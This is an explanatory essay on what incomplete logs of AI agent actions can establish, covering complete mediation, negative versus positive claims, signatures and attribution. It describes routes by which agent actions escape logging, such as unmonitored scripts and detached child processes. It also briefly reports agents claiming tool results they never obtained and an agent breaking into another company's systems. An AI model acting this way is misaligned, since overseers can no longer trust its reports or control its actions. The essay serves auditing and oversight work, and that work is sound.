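# What an Incomplete Log Can Prove About an AI Agent: Positive, Negative and Bounded Safety Claims

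## Agents, logs and the actions a log does not cover

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, such as by reading and writing files, running programs, querying databases and sending messages. People responsible for an agent often have to establish afterwards what it did, for instance to investigate a leaked document or to argue from past runs that the system is safe enough to use. Their main evidence is usually a log of the agent's actions, which can be accurate in every line and still leave out part of what happened. These gaps weaken some conclusions more than others. An entry showing that the agent opened a file is good evidence that it did, but the lack of an entry only counts as good evidence that it didn't if the agent had no way to open the file without leaving one.

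### From a model's request to a log entry

On its own, a language model turns text into text, so it can request a tool call but cannot execute one. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as the software that executes the call. Usage is still unsettled, and while Hugging Face distinguishes the harness from "scaffolding", Anthropic uses both words for the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results.

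A tool is an operation the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a command in the shell (the program that takes a user's typed commands to the operating system). A tool call is one structured request to use a tool. It contains the tool's name and an object holding its arguments, according to the glossary in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026). The harness parses the request, runs the matching code and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then makes another call or stops.

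Every tool call goes through the harness in a fixed format, which makes it the convenient place to keep a log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as something that both calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened during the run.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) give the most detailed account of what one log entry contains. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a virtual machine and compared images of its disk before and after each action. Every tool execution left a linked pair of records. One holds the tool's name, a call identifier and the arguments. The other repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and the time. For a shell command, the pair may also include the duration and the exit code, a number programs use to report success or failure. OpenTelemetry,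 a project that publishes common formats for software monitoring, also has fields for the identifier, arguments and result.

These fields record nearly everything about a call that reads a file. They record much less about a shell command, because the arguments are only the command line and the output is only what the program printed. A program that prints nothing leaves only its name, a duration and an exit code. Entries can also lack detail because of the log's design. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that registers a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call.

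A log usually also contains the model's own text, which is a different kind of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts a tool response or an exit status as an observation, and the model's statement of what the response means as an interpretation. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that the flight is booked. The log may record that statement exactly even if the airline's database contains no reservation.

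### Complete mediation

Computer security researchers faced the problem of uncovered actions fifty years ago, when people with different permissions began to share one machine. The United States Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, so it commissioned the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). Anderson's panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run his own programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. The third requirement supports the other two, because no one could otherwise establish that the mechanism works in all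 cases and that no program can bypass it.

Anderson's example of a failure is the Honeywell 635, where a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or print anything, though, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that check suspended. Even if the supervisor is counted as part of the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Similarly, when an agent issues a shell command, the harness handles the command but does not monitor the program that carries it out.

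In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed complete mediation among eight principles for designing protection: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They argued that the principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and that it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. It also counts against designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

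Both works are about permitting or refusing actions, whereas a log can record actions without refusing any. For logging, complete mediation means that every action of the relevant kind must pass through a checkpoint that records it. Mediation is incomplete if the action can take effect by some route that avoids the checkpoint. Each kind of action has to be assessed separately, because a company could have complete mediation for email but not for file access.

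Saltzer and Schroeder considered "compromise recording", which means recording break-ins instead of preventing them. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but the next legitimate user sees the damage. They thought the idea worked poorly in computers, where a break-in usually does no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo any other changes, including internal records of the tampering.

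They also called preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Anderson had made the corresponding point about "tiger teams", groups who test a system by trying to break into it. A team that got in had found a flaw, but if it failed, the only warranted conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. Someone who searches an incomplete log for misconduct and finds none is in much the same position, at least until they know something about what the log leaves out.

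### Faithful, unaltered, complete

"Reliable" is too vague a word for a log, because it can refer to any of three properties, and real logs can have some of them without the others. A log is faithful if every entry describes something that happened. It is unaltered if nobody has changed it since it was written, which security engineers call integrity. It is complete if every action of the relevant kind has an entry.

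Most available technology protects integrity. In a hash chain, each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. A digital signature ties the contents to the holder of a key. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of agent records on a scale from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures.

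None of this makes a log true or complete, as Dai and colleagues showed by experiment. They gave aider, a widely available coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and then made it record its runs inaccurately. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, which made the log incomplete. In another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced, which made the log unfaithful. The chain still verified on all 28 logs, because the harness computes the fingerprints over whatever it writes and the logs were not altered afterwards.

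*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signed records that link an agent's sessions to the software change they produced. Kainan and Hershman state that a valid signature establishes that a configured signer produced the content, but not that the content includes every relevant fact or that its statements are true. The signed envelope also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

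If someone deletes one line from an accurate log, the log is altered and no longer complete, but it is still faithful because every remaining entry is true. The same holds for any omission, so a faithful log can mislead a reader who treats a missing entry as evidence that the action did not happen. Entries can also be lost automatically. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's cleanup routine deletes runtime log files older than 24 hours, though the session transcripts stay on disk.

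Missing entries are hard to detect from inside the log, since the log looks the same whether an action went unrecorded or never happened. Nian and colleagues measure how many phases of a run (retries, approvals, hand-overs) a record covers, but their measure cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred without a record. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

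### How actions escape the log

Shell commands are the widest gap in most agent logs. When an agent runs a script, the harness records the command, but the script then runs as an ordinary process with whatever permissions its account has. It can open files, connect to the network and start further processes, called child processes. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an application's own trace may miss operations by dynamically generated scripts, native binaries and uninstrumented child processes, and it records events in the operating system's kernel for that reason. It also describes a child process that detaches itself from the session while the process that launched it exits, which cuts the visible connection to the agent. Operations can also go unlogged when nothing is trying to hide them. An ordinary software build starts many processes, but the agent's log may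 record only one line for the whole build.

Libraries can leave similar but less obvious gaps in a log. Instrumenting software means adding code that reports its events, and an application's trace contains only the events that instrumented components report. If a developer instruments the company's file functions but not a third-party library that opens its own network connections, the log will record the file operations but not the library's network traffic.

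When an agent shares an account with people, its actions may well leave a record, but the record does not identify who acted. Saltzer and Schroeder call an entity to which a system grants authority a "principal", and a principal that several individuals may use a "protection group". If an agent sends mail from its operator's account, the mail server can attribute a message only to the account, so an investigator may mistake the operator's message for the agent's, or the reverse. Shared files raise a related difficulty. Gruber and Hilgert could recover earlier versions of a file from the edits in OpenClaw's transcript, but not changes that the user made outside the agent's tools.

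The harness itself can also lose entries. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and Dai and colleagues found that it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Other parts of a run may be recorded in a different file. OpenClaw can delegate work to subagents, which are temporary helpers with their own transcripts, and can run scheduled jobs in separate sessions, so an investigator who has only the main transcript has an incomplete log even if no entries were lost. Some of what a harness does never enters the agent's log. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a separate monitor for the harness's own function calls, because the record of the agent's messages and tool calls does not fully show them.

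### An example log

A small invented case brings these gaps together. A company's agent has the job of preparing a report on customers for a manager. Its log reads:

1. Read notes.txt.
2. Read customers.csv.
3. Shell: run report.py. Duration 40 seconds. Nothing recorded of what the script did.
4. Approval of report.pdf, written by a separate approval service.
5. Email report.pdf to the manager, through the mail gateway.
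6. End of run.

The harness wrote every entry except the approval. If we assume for now that the log is accurate and unaltered, the only doubt is whether it is complete, and most of that doubt concerns entry 3. The script report.py presumably used the customer data to produce report.pdf, but this is an inference, since no entry records the creation of report.pdf. During those 40 seconds the script may also have read payroll.csv or sent a message through a mail server other than the company's gateway. The six entries would be the same whether or not it did. Whether the script could do these things depends on its permissions and the network around it, and the log describes neither.

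Two phrases need fixing before anyone can test claims against this log. An email counts as approved if the approval service approved its attachment before the email went. Data counts as sent out if it leaves the company, by email or any other route; the manager is inside the company. An auditor might then want to assert any of the following about the run:

- The agent read customers.csv.
- The agent never read payroll.csv.
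- The agent sent no email outside the company.
- Every email the agent sent had approval.
- The agent sent no customer data out after reading it.

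## When a log settles a claim

Two of the auditor's claims about the customer report look alike: that the agent read customers.csv, and that it never read payroll.csv. The six-line log settles only the first. The second would remain open even if the harness had recorded every other step in ten times the detail. Explaining the difference requires an exact definition of what it means for a log to settle a claim.

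### The histories behind a log

We assume that the log L is faithful, and that someone has listed the routes by which the agent's actions can take effect and sorted them into covered and uncovered. Every action on a covered route leaves an entry in the log, but an action on an uncovered route may not. A history is compatible with L if deleting zero or more of its events on uncovered routes leaves exactly the entries of L, in the same order. H(L) is the set of all histories compatible with L.

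H(L) is the set of all histories we can make by inserting any number of uncovered-route events into L, wherever they could have happened. Inserting none gives L itself, the history in which nothing went unrecorded. If the assumptions are right, the real history is also in the set, but nothing in L distinguishes it from the others.

Given L, a claim is sound if it is true in every history in H(L), refuted if it is false in all of them, and undecidable if it is true in some and false in others. An undecidable claim may still be very probable.

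In the example, the uncovered route is the script in entry 3. If the script could have read payroll.csv or sent mail without going through the gateway, and its actions count as the agent's, then H(L) contains the six entries alone, the six entries plus either of those actions, and infinitely many others.

### Inserting events

A claim *survives insertion* if adding an uncovered-route event to a history never turns the claim from true to false. Any claim that is true of L and survives insertion is sound.

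The proof is by induction. Any history in H(L) consists of L plus a finite number of inserted events, so one can build it from L by adding those events one at a time. The claim is true of L, and each addition leaves it true because it survives insertion. It is therefore true of every history in H(L).

"The agent read customers.csv" meets both conditions. Entry 2 makes it true of L, and no further event can make it false. Whatever else the script did unseen, even if it deleted the file or opened a thousand others, the agent still read customers.csv.

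By contrast, no log makes the claim "Y never occurred" sound if Y could have happened on an uncovered route during the run, because H(L) always contains a history in which the claim is false. If L records Y, that history is L itself. If L does not record Y, adding one occurrence of Y on the uncovered route produces such a history, which is in H(L) because deleting that occurrence gives back L.

Take the claim that payroll.csv was not read. The claim is true if only the events in L happened, but false if report.py also opened payroll.csv between entries 3 and 4. Both histories produce the same six entries, so the claim is undecidable from L. A longer log of the covered routes would not help, because the script could still open the file between two entries without being logged. The claim becomes sound only if something removes the history with the read from H(L), such as a complete record of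 the files the script opened that does not list payroll.csv, or a permission setting that stops the script from opening it.

Whether a claim is sound therefore depends partly on whether Y "could have happened." Wrongly including impossible histories in H(L) can lead an auditor to reject sound claims, but leaving out a possible history is worse because it can lead the auditor to accept an unsound one.

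Entry 2 refutes the claim "the agent never read customers.csv" because it establishes that the agent did read the file. A faithful but incomplete log can thus establish positive claims and refute negative ones. If an event might have gone unrecorded, the log cannot refute the claim that it happened or establish the claim that it didn't.

### Wording and logic

People who write claims about agents seldom use the word "never". They prefer to say what the agent did, but many of these affirmative sentences are negative claims, meaning that one more event could make them false.

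| Claim as worded | Equivalent claim | One event that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always complied with the rules | No action broke a rule | A single breach |
| The agent did only X | Nothing other than X occurred | A single action of another kind |
| Every action was approved | No action lacked approval | A single unapproved action |
| The agent stayed in scope | No action fell outside the scope | A single action outside it |
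| The agent broke the rule against X | X occurred | None |

The last row, which sounds like the most serious accusation in the table, is the only claim there that an incomplete log can establish. The reassuring claims all depend on nothing having happened beyond what was logged. A claim can also be positive despite negative wording. "The agent did not leave notes.txt unread" means that the agent read the file, which entry 1 settles.

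What "always complied" means depends on whether the rule requires an action or forbids one. If the only rule was that the agent must email the report to the manager, entry 5 would establish compliance. Most safety rules forbid actions, so complying with them means that the agent did not take those actions.

The claim "every action was approved" is negative in that one unapproved action makes it false, but it is also mixed, because its truth depends on approvals that did occur. An unlogged action can make the claim false, while an unlogged approval can make it true, so an incomplete log may not refute the claim even when it contains an action and no approval.

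### An auditor with more than one record

Zhao (2026) works through this case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Nian and colleagues provide a framework for judging whether one action complied with a policy, and the chapter extends it to claims that every action in a stated scope and period complied.

Zhao's model has two kinds of record-keeper. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may omit actions but never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway or an authorization server run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records. A "world" is one history of the period, together with all the records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule classifies a claim as "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable" using only the records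 it reads. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim holds and "contradicted" only when the claim fails.

This case is harder than the customer report because the audited party may omit anything from its own log. An auditor who has only that log must treat every route as uncovered. Only the independent writers' records offer any coverage.

By Lemma 1, if a claim is true in one world and false in another, and a sound rule receives the same records in both, the rule must return "undecidable" in both. Identical records produce identical verdicts, so "supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

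Zhao illustrates the lemma with an agent in two possible worlds. In one, the agent sends two emails, a and b, each under a valid grant (a recorded permission from the authorization server). In the other, it also sends a third email, c, without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The agent's logs are identical in both worlds, so no rule based only on those logs can determine whether every email had a grant. If a gateway recorded c, its log would differ between the two worlds.

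In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) reaches nearly the same condition for legal evidence: a record can settle a question only if the answer is a function of the record's content, so it cannot if two worlds share that record but have different answers. Janssen's examples involve missing detail, whereas Zhao's involve missing events. A log may record that a message was sent but not whether its contents belonged to a legally protected category. Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant step records a field the policy depends on, the policy is undecidable however many events the log contains. Entry 5 is missing this kind of detail because it names report.pdf but doesn't record whether the file contained customer data. H(L) as defined above allows only for missing events. It could also allow for missing detail if we added the histories that differ from L in whatever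 its entries leave out, and Lemma 1 would apply to them unchanged.

Proposition 1 is titled "One exception suffices". Suppose the policy requires a grant for every action in scope, the records show such an action, and the log of grants is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant that covers it. Then "contradicted" is correct in every world with these records. The action occurred in every such world, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions. Any grant covering it would be in the grant log, because that log is complete and the audited party cannot alter it. Since the log contains none, the action had no grant and the claim is false.

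The proof uses completeness once, in its second half, and the result fails without it. If the authorization server sometimes loses entries, a world in which nobody granted permission may have a twin with the same records, in which somebody did grant it and the server lost the entry. If every other action in the twin had its grant, the claim is true there and false in the original, so by Lemma 1 the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao draws this conclusion about an email sent during an hour for which a storage migration had destroyed the grant records, and warns that reporting a breach would be an error.

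The customer report gives the same result if one deletes entry 4. The log then shows an email with no recorded approval, which proves a breach of "every email the agent sent had approval" only if the approval service reliably records every approval. If the service can fail to write an entry, a history with an approval just before entry 5 is also compatible with the log. To refute the claim, an auditor has to establish that an email went out and that no approval preceded it. The log is good evidence of the email, but the missing approval is a negative claim and needs a complete record of approvals. By contrast, one faithful entry for an external email shows that the agent broke a flat rule against emailing anyone outside the company, whatever other records are lost.

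By Corollary 1, a sound rule never returns "supported" if every world could gain a violating action in scope without changing the independent records the rule reads. If the claim already fails, "supported" is wrong. If the claim holds, a violating action can be added and the audited party can omit it from its log. The claim then fails on the same records, so Lemma 1 applies.

This is the same insertion argument, with Y as "an action that violated the policy". The condition holds whenever the auditor reads only the audited party's own log, whether or not the log is signed. Zhao says explicitly that the corollary states a necessary condition. To support a claim, an auditor needs both something stronger, such as a gateway that no action can bypass, and evidence that each recorded action followed the policy.

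These proofs are short because the model already assumes most of what they need. Its assumption that the audited party never fabricates entries is a real restriction, since Dai and colleagues made a coding harness record a sentence that its language model had never produced. Relaxing the assumption would not make any more claims supported, because it only adds possible worlds. It could undermine contradicted verdicts that rest on the agent's own entry for the offending action, but not those where a gateway recorded the action and identified the agent as its source.

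### Open and closed worlds in databases

Database researchers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they had to decide what a program should answer if a fact was not in the database. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) named the two usual policies. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats a basic fact as false if it cannot prove it, while under the open-world assumption it treats the fact as unknown.

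Reiter's example of a sensible closed world is an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. In another example, a table records which of four teachers teach which students, and two of them teach student B. Someone who asks who does not teach B expects the other two names, but under the open-world assumption the answer is an empty list, because nothing in the table rules out that they teach B as well. Reiter points out that reading absence as falsity "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline has that knowledge of its own timetable, but the harness that logged report.py did not have a complete record of the script.

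Reiter also shows that the closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement that P is true of a or of b. The program can prove neither alternative, so it takes both to be false, which contradicts the statement. Similarly, if the records show only that a message came from an email account the agent shares with its operator, someone who treats everything the records do not prove as false will conclude that neither of them sent it.

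In *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (1984), Imieliński and Lipski formalize open worlds in a way very close to H(L). They define Rep(T) as the set of complete tables that a table T with unknown values might represent. Under the open-world assumption, if a table belongs to Rep(T), so does every larger table that contains it, which they observe is equivalent to being unable to represent negative information. They also define a closed-world version in which unknown values can be filled in but no rows can be added, so a missing row counts as a negative fact. For queries that never subtract one table from another, the same procedure gives the same answers in both versions. For the same reason, the claim that the agent read customers.csv is sound whether or not the log is complete.

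Later work uses the term "certain answer" for a result that holds in every complete database an incomplete one could represent, which is the same requirement as soundness. In *When is Naïve Evaluation Possible?*, Gheerbrant, Libkin and Sirangelo (2013) study when a program can find certain answers by running the query on the incomplete data as though it were complete. They prove that for yes-or-no queries, under mild conditions, this works exactly when the query is weakly monotone, meaning that if it is true of the incomplete data, it is also true in every complete database the data could represent.

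Applied to logs, the theorem means that a reader can safely judge a claim's truth directly from any possible log exactly when the claim survives insertion. The induction above proves one direction. For the other, suppose that a claim is true of some history and that adding one uncovered-route event makes it false. If that event occurred but the log contained only the original history, a reader would wrongly call the claim true.

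One of their counterexamples has the same form as "every action was approved". The query is true if every x in the database has a y such that the pair (x, y) is recorded. It is true on the data they give, but it is not certain in an open world, because a new pair can introduce a value that isn't the first element of any pair, just as a new email can arrive without an approval.

A verdict of "undecidable" may be accurate, but it gives an auditor little to do next. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes a more useful approach for privacy rules, in which a log marks each basic statement as true, false or unknown. An algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy of what remains to be checked. Once the algorithm has found a policy true or false, no later information can reverse the result.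 This guarantee fails if someone marks an unrecorded event as false instead of unknown.

One of their example policies allows a hospital to send a patient's health information only to the patient's own doctor for treatment, or with the patient's prior consent. The algorithm checks each recorded transmission and adds a condition to the residual policy for any transmission not yet in the log. In the customer report, "every email the agent sent had approval" would reduce in the same way. Entries 4 and 5 show that the email to the manager had approval, and the residual claim is that any email missing from the log also had approval. Garg and colleagues estimate that, given the relevant instances, a program could automatically check every basic condition in 17 of the 84 disclosure clauses in the main US health privacy rule, and at least 80 percent of the basic conditions in another 24.

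### The sceptic's objection

Someone might object that this definition of soundness would make every negative claim unsound. If H(L) contains the histories that could have produced L, there seems to be no reason to stop at scripts. The agent might have exploited an unknown flaw in the operating system or used a forgotten network connection, and no log can rule these out. If H(L) also includes histories in which log entries were invented, positive claims fail as well.

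That doesn't follow, because H(L) contains only the histories that fit two assumptions, that the log is faithful and that the listed routes are the ones that exist. A claim is sound only relative to these assumptions, so whoever makes it has to state them.

Database curators can handle a similar problem the same way, by declaring particular parts of the data complete. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, note that if every missing fact is treated as unknown, no query can be answered "no", while if every missing fact is treated as false, some queries are answered "no" when they should stay open. If a curator declares the list of people Marie Curie advised complete, and Louis de Broglie isn't on it, one may infer that she did not advise him, without assuming that the list of her awards is also complete. Similarly,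 if every email through the gateway is declared to have a log entry, a missing entry shows that the email did not go through the gateway, but what report.py did remains open.

However, the declaration has to cover the kind of record that might be missing. Razniewski and colleagues describe the shortcut of assuming that if a database lists at least one award for a person, it lists them all. They report that this assumption is often correct in knowledge bases, but it would be a poor guess for agent logs. Entries 1 and 2 record files read through the harness's file tool, but that is no reason to think the log also includes files that a script opened.

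The objection still has some force, because "these are all the routes" is itself a negative claim that no other route exists. One forgotten route makes it false, and the log cannot support it. An engineer can support it with other evidence, by inspecting the account's permissions and the network rules before the run and by trying to get around the gateway. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) treats completeness as a property to build into the component that permits or refuses an agent's tool calls. In some designs, this component stores its records separately from its decisions, so a record can be lost while the action goes ahead. In others, it gives no answer until the record is safely stored, which prevents that loss, but only for calls that reach the component.

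Negative claims depend on the list of routes more than positive claims do. If an investigator discovers a forgotten route, H(L) grows, but only by further insertions. The claim that the agent read customers.csv survives those insertions, so it depends on the log being faithful but not on the list of routes being right. A negative claim that was sound under the old list may not be sound under the new one. An auditor who asserts that the agent never read payroll.csv therefore has to publish the list of routes with the claim, so that critics can name any route that is missing.

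## What the claim "the agent did X" requires

Finding unlogged actions, however many, does not refute the claim that the agent emailed report.pdf to the manager. The claim can still be wrong, because entry 5 may be false or may prove less than a reader assumes. "The agent sent the email" can mean that the model requested it, that the harness executed the request, that the message arrived, or that this agent was responsible rather than a person using the same account. Each of these needs its own evidence.

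### Four claims in one sentence

Entries 3 and 5 of the example log show how far the four claims can differ.

| Claim | Entry 3: run report.py | Entry 5: email report.pdf | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model requested it | The model asked for this command | The model asked to send this file to the manager | The model provider's copy of the reply |
| The harness executed it | The script started and ran | The harness passed the message to the gateway | The operating system's record of the process; the gateway's record of the submission |
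| The effect occurred | The script produced or changed something | The message reached the manager's mailbox | The files themselves; the gateway's delivery log |
| This agent caused it | This run started the script | This agent sent the message, not someone else on the account | The chain of parent processes; a credential that only this agent holds |

A model can request a tool call that never runs, so any log that records requests before they run can contain calls that were never executed. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The harness ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, so if a model put a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the call was never executed and the answer reported a result that no tool had returned. Depending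 on the model, agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5 percent of traces. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, and Gurram traces the problem largely to that one harness, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

A harness can also execute something other than what the model requested. In another of Gurram's experiments, software intercepted the first tool call of a run and replaced one argument before execution, for example changing London to Manchester. The logs kept both versions. If they had kept only one, an auditor could have established either which city the model asked about or which city the tool looked up, but not both.

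Showing that a call was executed does not establish what effect it had. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, through which the agent receives a tool's response, from the effect channel, through which the tool changes the world. The paper calls a tool atomic if its response accurately describes how the call changed the state. Many real services are not atomic. A connection may time out after the server has acted, so the harness logs an error for an email that the manager received. A service may also return HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, after carrying out only part of a request.

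An action logged as an error may therefore have had some effect, and one logged as a success may not have had its full effect. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose checking a postcondition, a statement about the world that is true only if the action had its full effect. If an agent was supposed to record an invoice, for example, finding a row in the table is not enough, since the row may have the wrong amount. Their checker returns true, false or unknown. It includes "unknown" because some databases take time to show an update, and a check made too early would otherwise report a failure. For entry 5, a suitable postcondition is that the gateway delivered a message to the manager with an attachment identical to report.pdf.

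*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) extends this point to whole tasks. A successful call does not show that the agent completed its task correctly, because a fault can lie in the agent, the tool or the software connecting them. The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of agent runs labelled for risky behavior, includes a category for agents that report success after a tool has returned a failure, such as telling the user that an email was sent when the email tool had returned an error. Its labelling rules require the action and the later report to be judged separately.

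By these standards, entry 3 establishes only that report.py started and ran for 40 seconds. The entry has no exit code, so the script may have crashed. Anyone claiming that the agent produced report.pdf has to look at the file itself or find a record of which process wrote it.

### Whose action it was

If the agent and its operator share an email account, the gateway's delivery log cannot show which of them sent report.pdf. More entries with the same fields would not help, because none of those fields distinguishes the agent from the operator.

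In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log contains three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The authorization server has no record of permission for the fourth email, which would make it a breach if the agent sent it. Nobody can tell who sent it, so the verdict for that email is undecidable. A field in the gateway's log identifying the program that submitted each message could settle the question.

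An email that appears in both logs is much easier to attribute. In Zhao's example of an email that met the policy, the agent, the authorization server and the gateway all recorded the same recipient and attachment fingerprint, and the server logged the approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery. The operator could in principle have sent an identical file to the same person at that moment, but if the agent's own entry is true, there is no reason to think so.

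When there is no such match, an investigator may argue by elimination that the agent must have sent the message because the operator was on a flight without internet access. This positive conclusion depends on the negative claim that nobody else used the account. One forgotten session on the operator's home computer would undermine it. Attribution by elimination therefore needs a complete record of who used the account, unlike the claim "the agent read customers.csv".

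The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from users' actions. It recommends explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what a user has authorized it to do but remains identifiable as a separate party. An investigator then no longer has to account for what everyone else was doing, but must still assume that nobody copied the agent's credential.

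Even when we know which agent acted, we may not know for whom. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that serve several people in organizations whose records do not show who was behind each task. It recommends giving each agent a permanent identifier linked to a named owner, and advises against running an agent under a shared credential or the credential of the person it works for. Transcripts can also mislead about this. Gruber and Hilgert note that in an OpenClaw subagent's transcript, messages labelled as the user's may have come from the main agent. They treat attribution as interpretation of the evidence and include "indeterminate" among their categories for an action's origin.

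The necessary records may also belong to different organizations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an affected service can see what an agent did to it, while the model's vendor can see the model calls and the account that paid for them. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations were connected.

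### When the harness is the only writer

The argument so far depends on the log's entries being true. Dai and colleagues examined how far an auditor can check this. They call a record hearsay if the harness wrote all of it. To audit the source code of sixteen coding-agent frameworks, they had a language model score each one three times, then repeated the scoring with a second vendor's model. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept an append-only audit log, though a reader still had to trust the harness, and the other thirteen had no such log. The sample excludes Claude Code, whose source is not public.

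They then ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for 140 runs. Eight tasks reproduced faults from real production systems in small new codebases, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of coding problems. Three language models from different vendors read the resulting logs, named the fault in the code and quoted their evidence. A program classified each quotation by where it appeared, counting the agent's own statements as narration, and tool output and files supplied by the benchmark as corroboration.

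The researchers also altered copies of 115 logs by removing, rewriting or adding a passage, to test whether readers notice false records. The three models and a panel of volunteers judged both the altered and the clean copies.

| Reader | Runs where it named the fault | Quotations corroborated, by the program's count | Quotations corroborated, by the reader's own count | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
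|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | not comparable | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

All three models usually reached the right diagnosis but overrated their evidence, by 18 points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. The program's count is lenient because it includes tool output that the harness recorded. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quotations came from material the harness had not written. Gemini had a high detection rate, but it also flagged two in five clean logs.

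Missing passages were harder to notice than invented ones. The researchers asked Claude directly whether each of the 28 falsified aider logs was faithful. In 14 of them, an invented sentence reported that all the tests passed, and Claude identified it every time. It called 7 of the 14 logs with an omission unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs, so it could hardly tell those two groups apart. An invented test result may look suspicious because it has no test output beside it, but an omission may leave no such inconsistency.

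Some calls were missing from the logs even though nobody had tampered with them. In 28 runs of SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved log. SWE-agent refuses replies that contain multiple calls, which accounted for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 had an argument that it rejects, and Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. The refused calls never ran, so the log is missing requests rather than executed actions in those cases. Those requests still matter to an investigator who wants to know whether the model ever tried to do something forbidden.

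### What signatures and hash chains add

The hash chain worked as designed when it verified on all 28 falsified aider logs. It protects entries from later changes but does not check whether they describe what happened.

Zhao's Corollary 3 extends Corollary 1 to protected logs. If the audited party leaves a violating action out of its log, the signed entries don't change, and neither does any checkpoint (a fingerprint of those entries held by an outside party). The signatures and checkpoints still verify, so none of these protections can justify "supported".

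The same reasoning applies to invented entries, which Zhao's model rules out. A harness could write and sign "read customers.csv" whether or not it had read the file, and the signature would verify either way.

Positive claims still depend on the log's integrity, because someone may have replaced an entry that was true when written. How much a chain helps depends on who else holds a copy of its latest fingerprint. If nobody else does, whoever controls the log can change an old entry, recompute every later fingerprint and sign the result again. Zhao's auditor has this problem with the log of three emails. The log passes verification, but without an outside checkpoint the auditor can't rule out that the whole chain was replaced.

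### Comparing two records in both directions

To find false entries and omissions, an auditor needs an account of the same run from a source other than the software that wrote the log. OpenClaw writes the start and end of each tool call to both a runtime log and its transcript, and Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a call found only in the runtime log may indicate tampering with the transcript. Comparing the two files can expose someone who edited only one of them, but a harness that misreports an action could misreport it in both.

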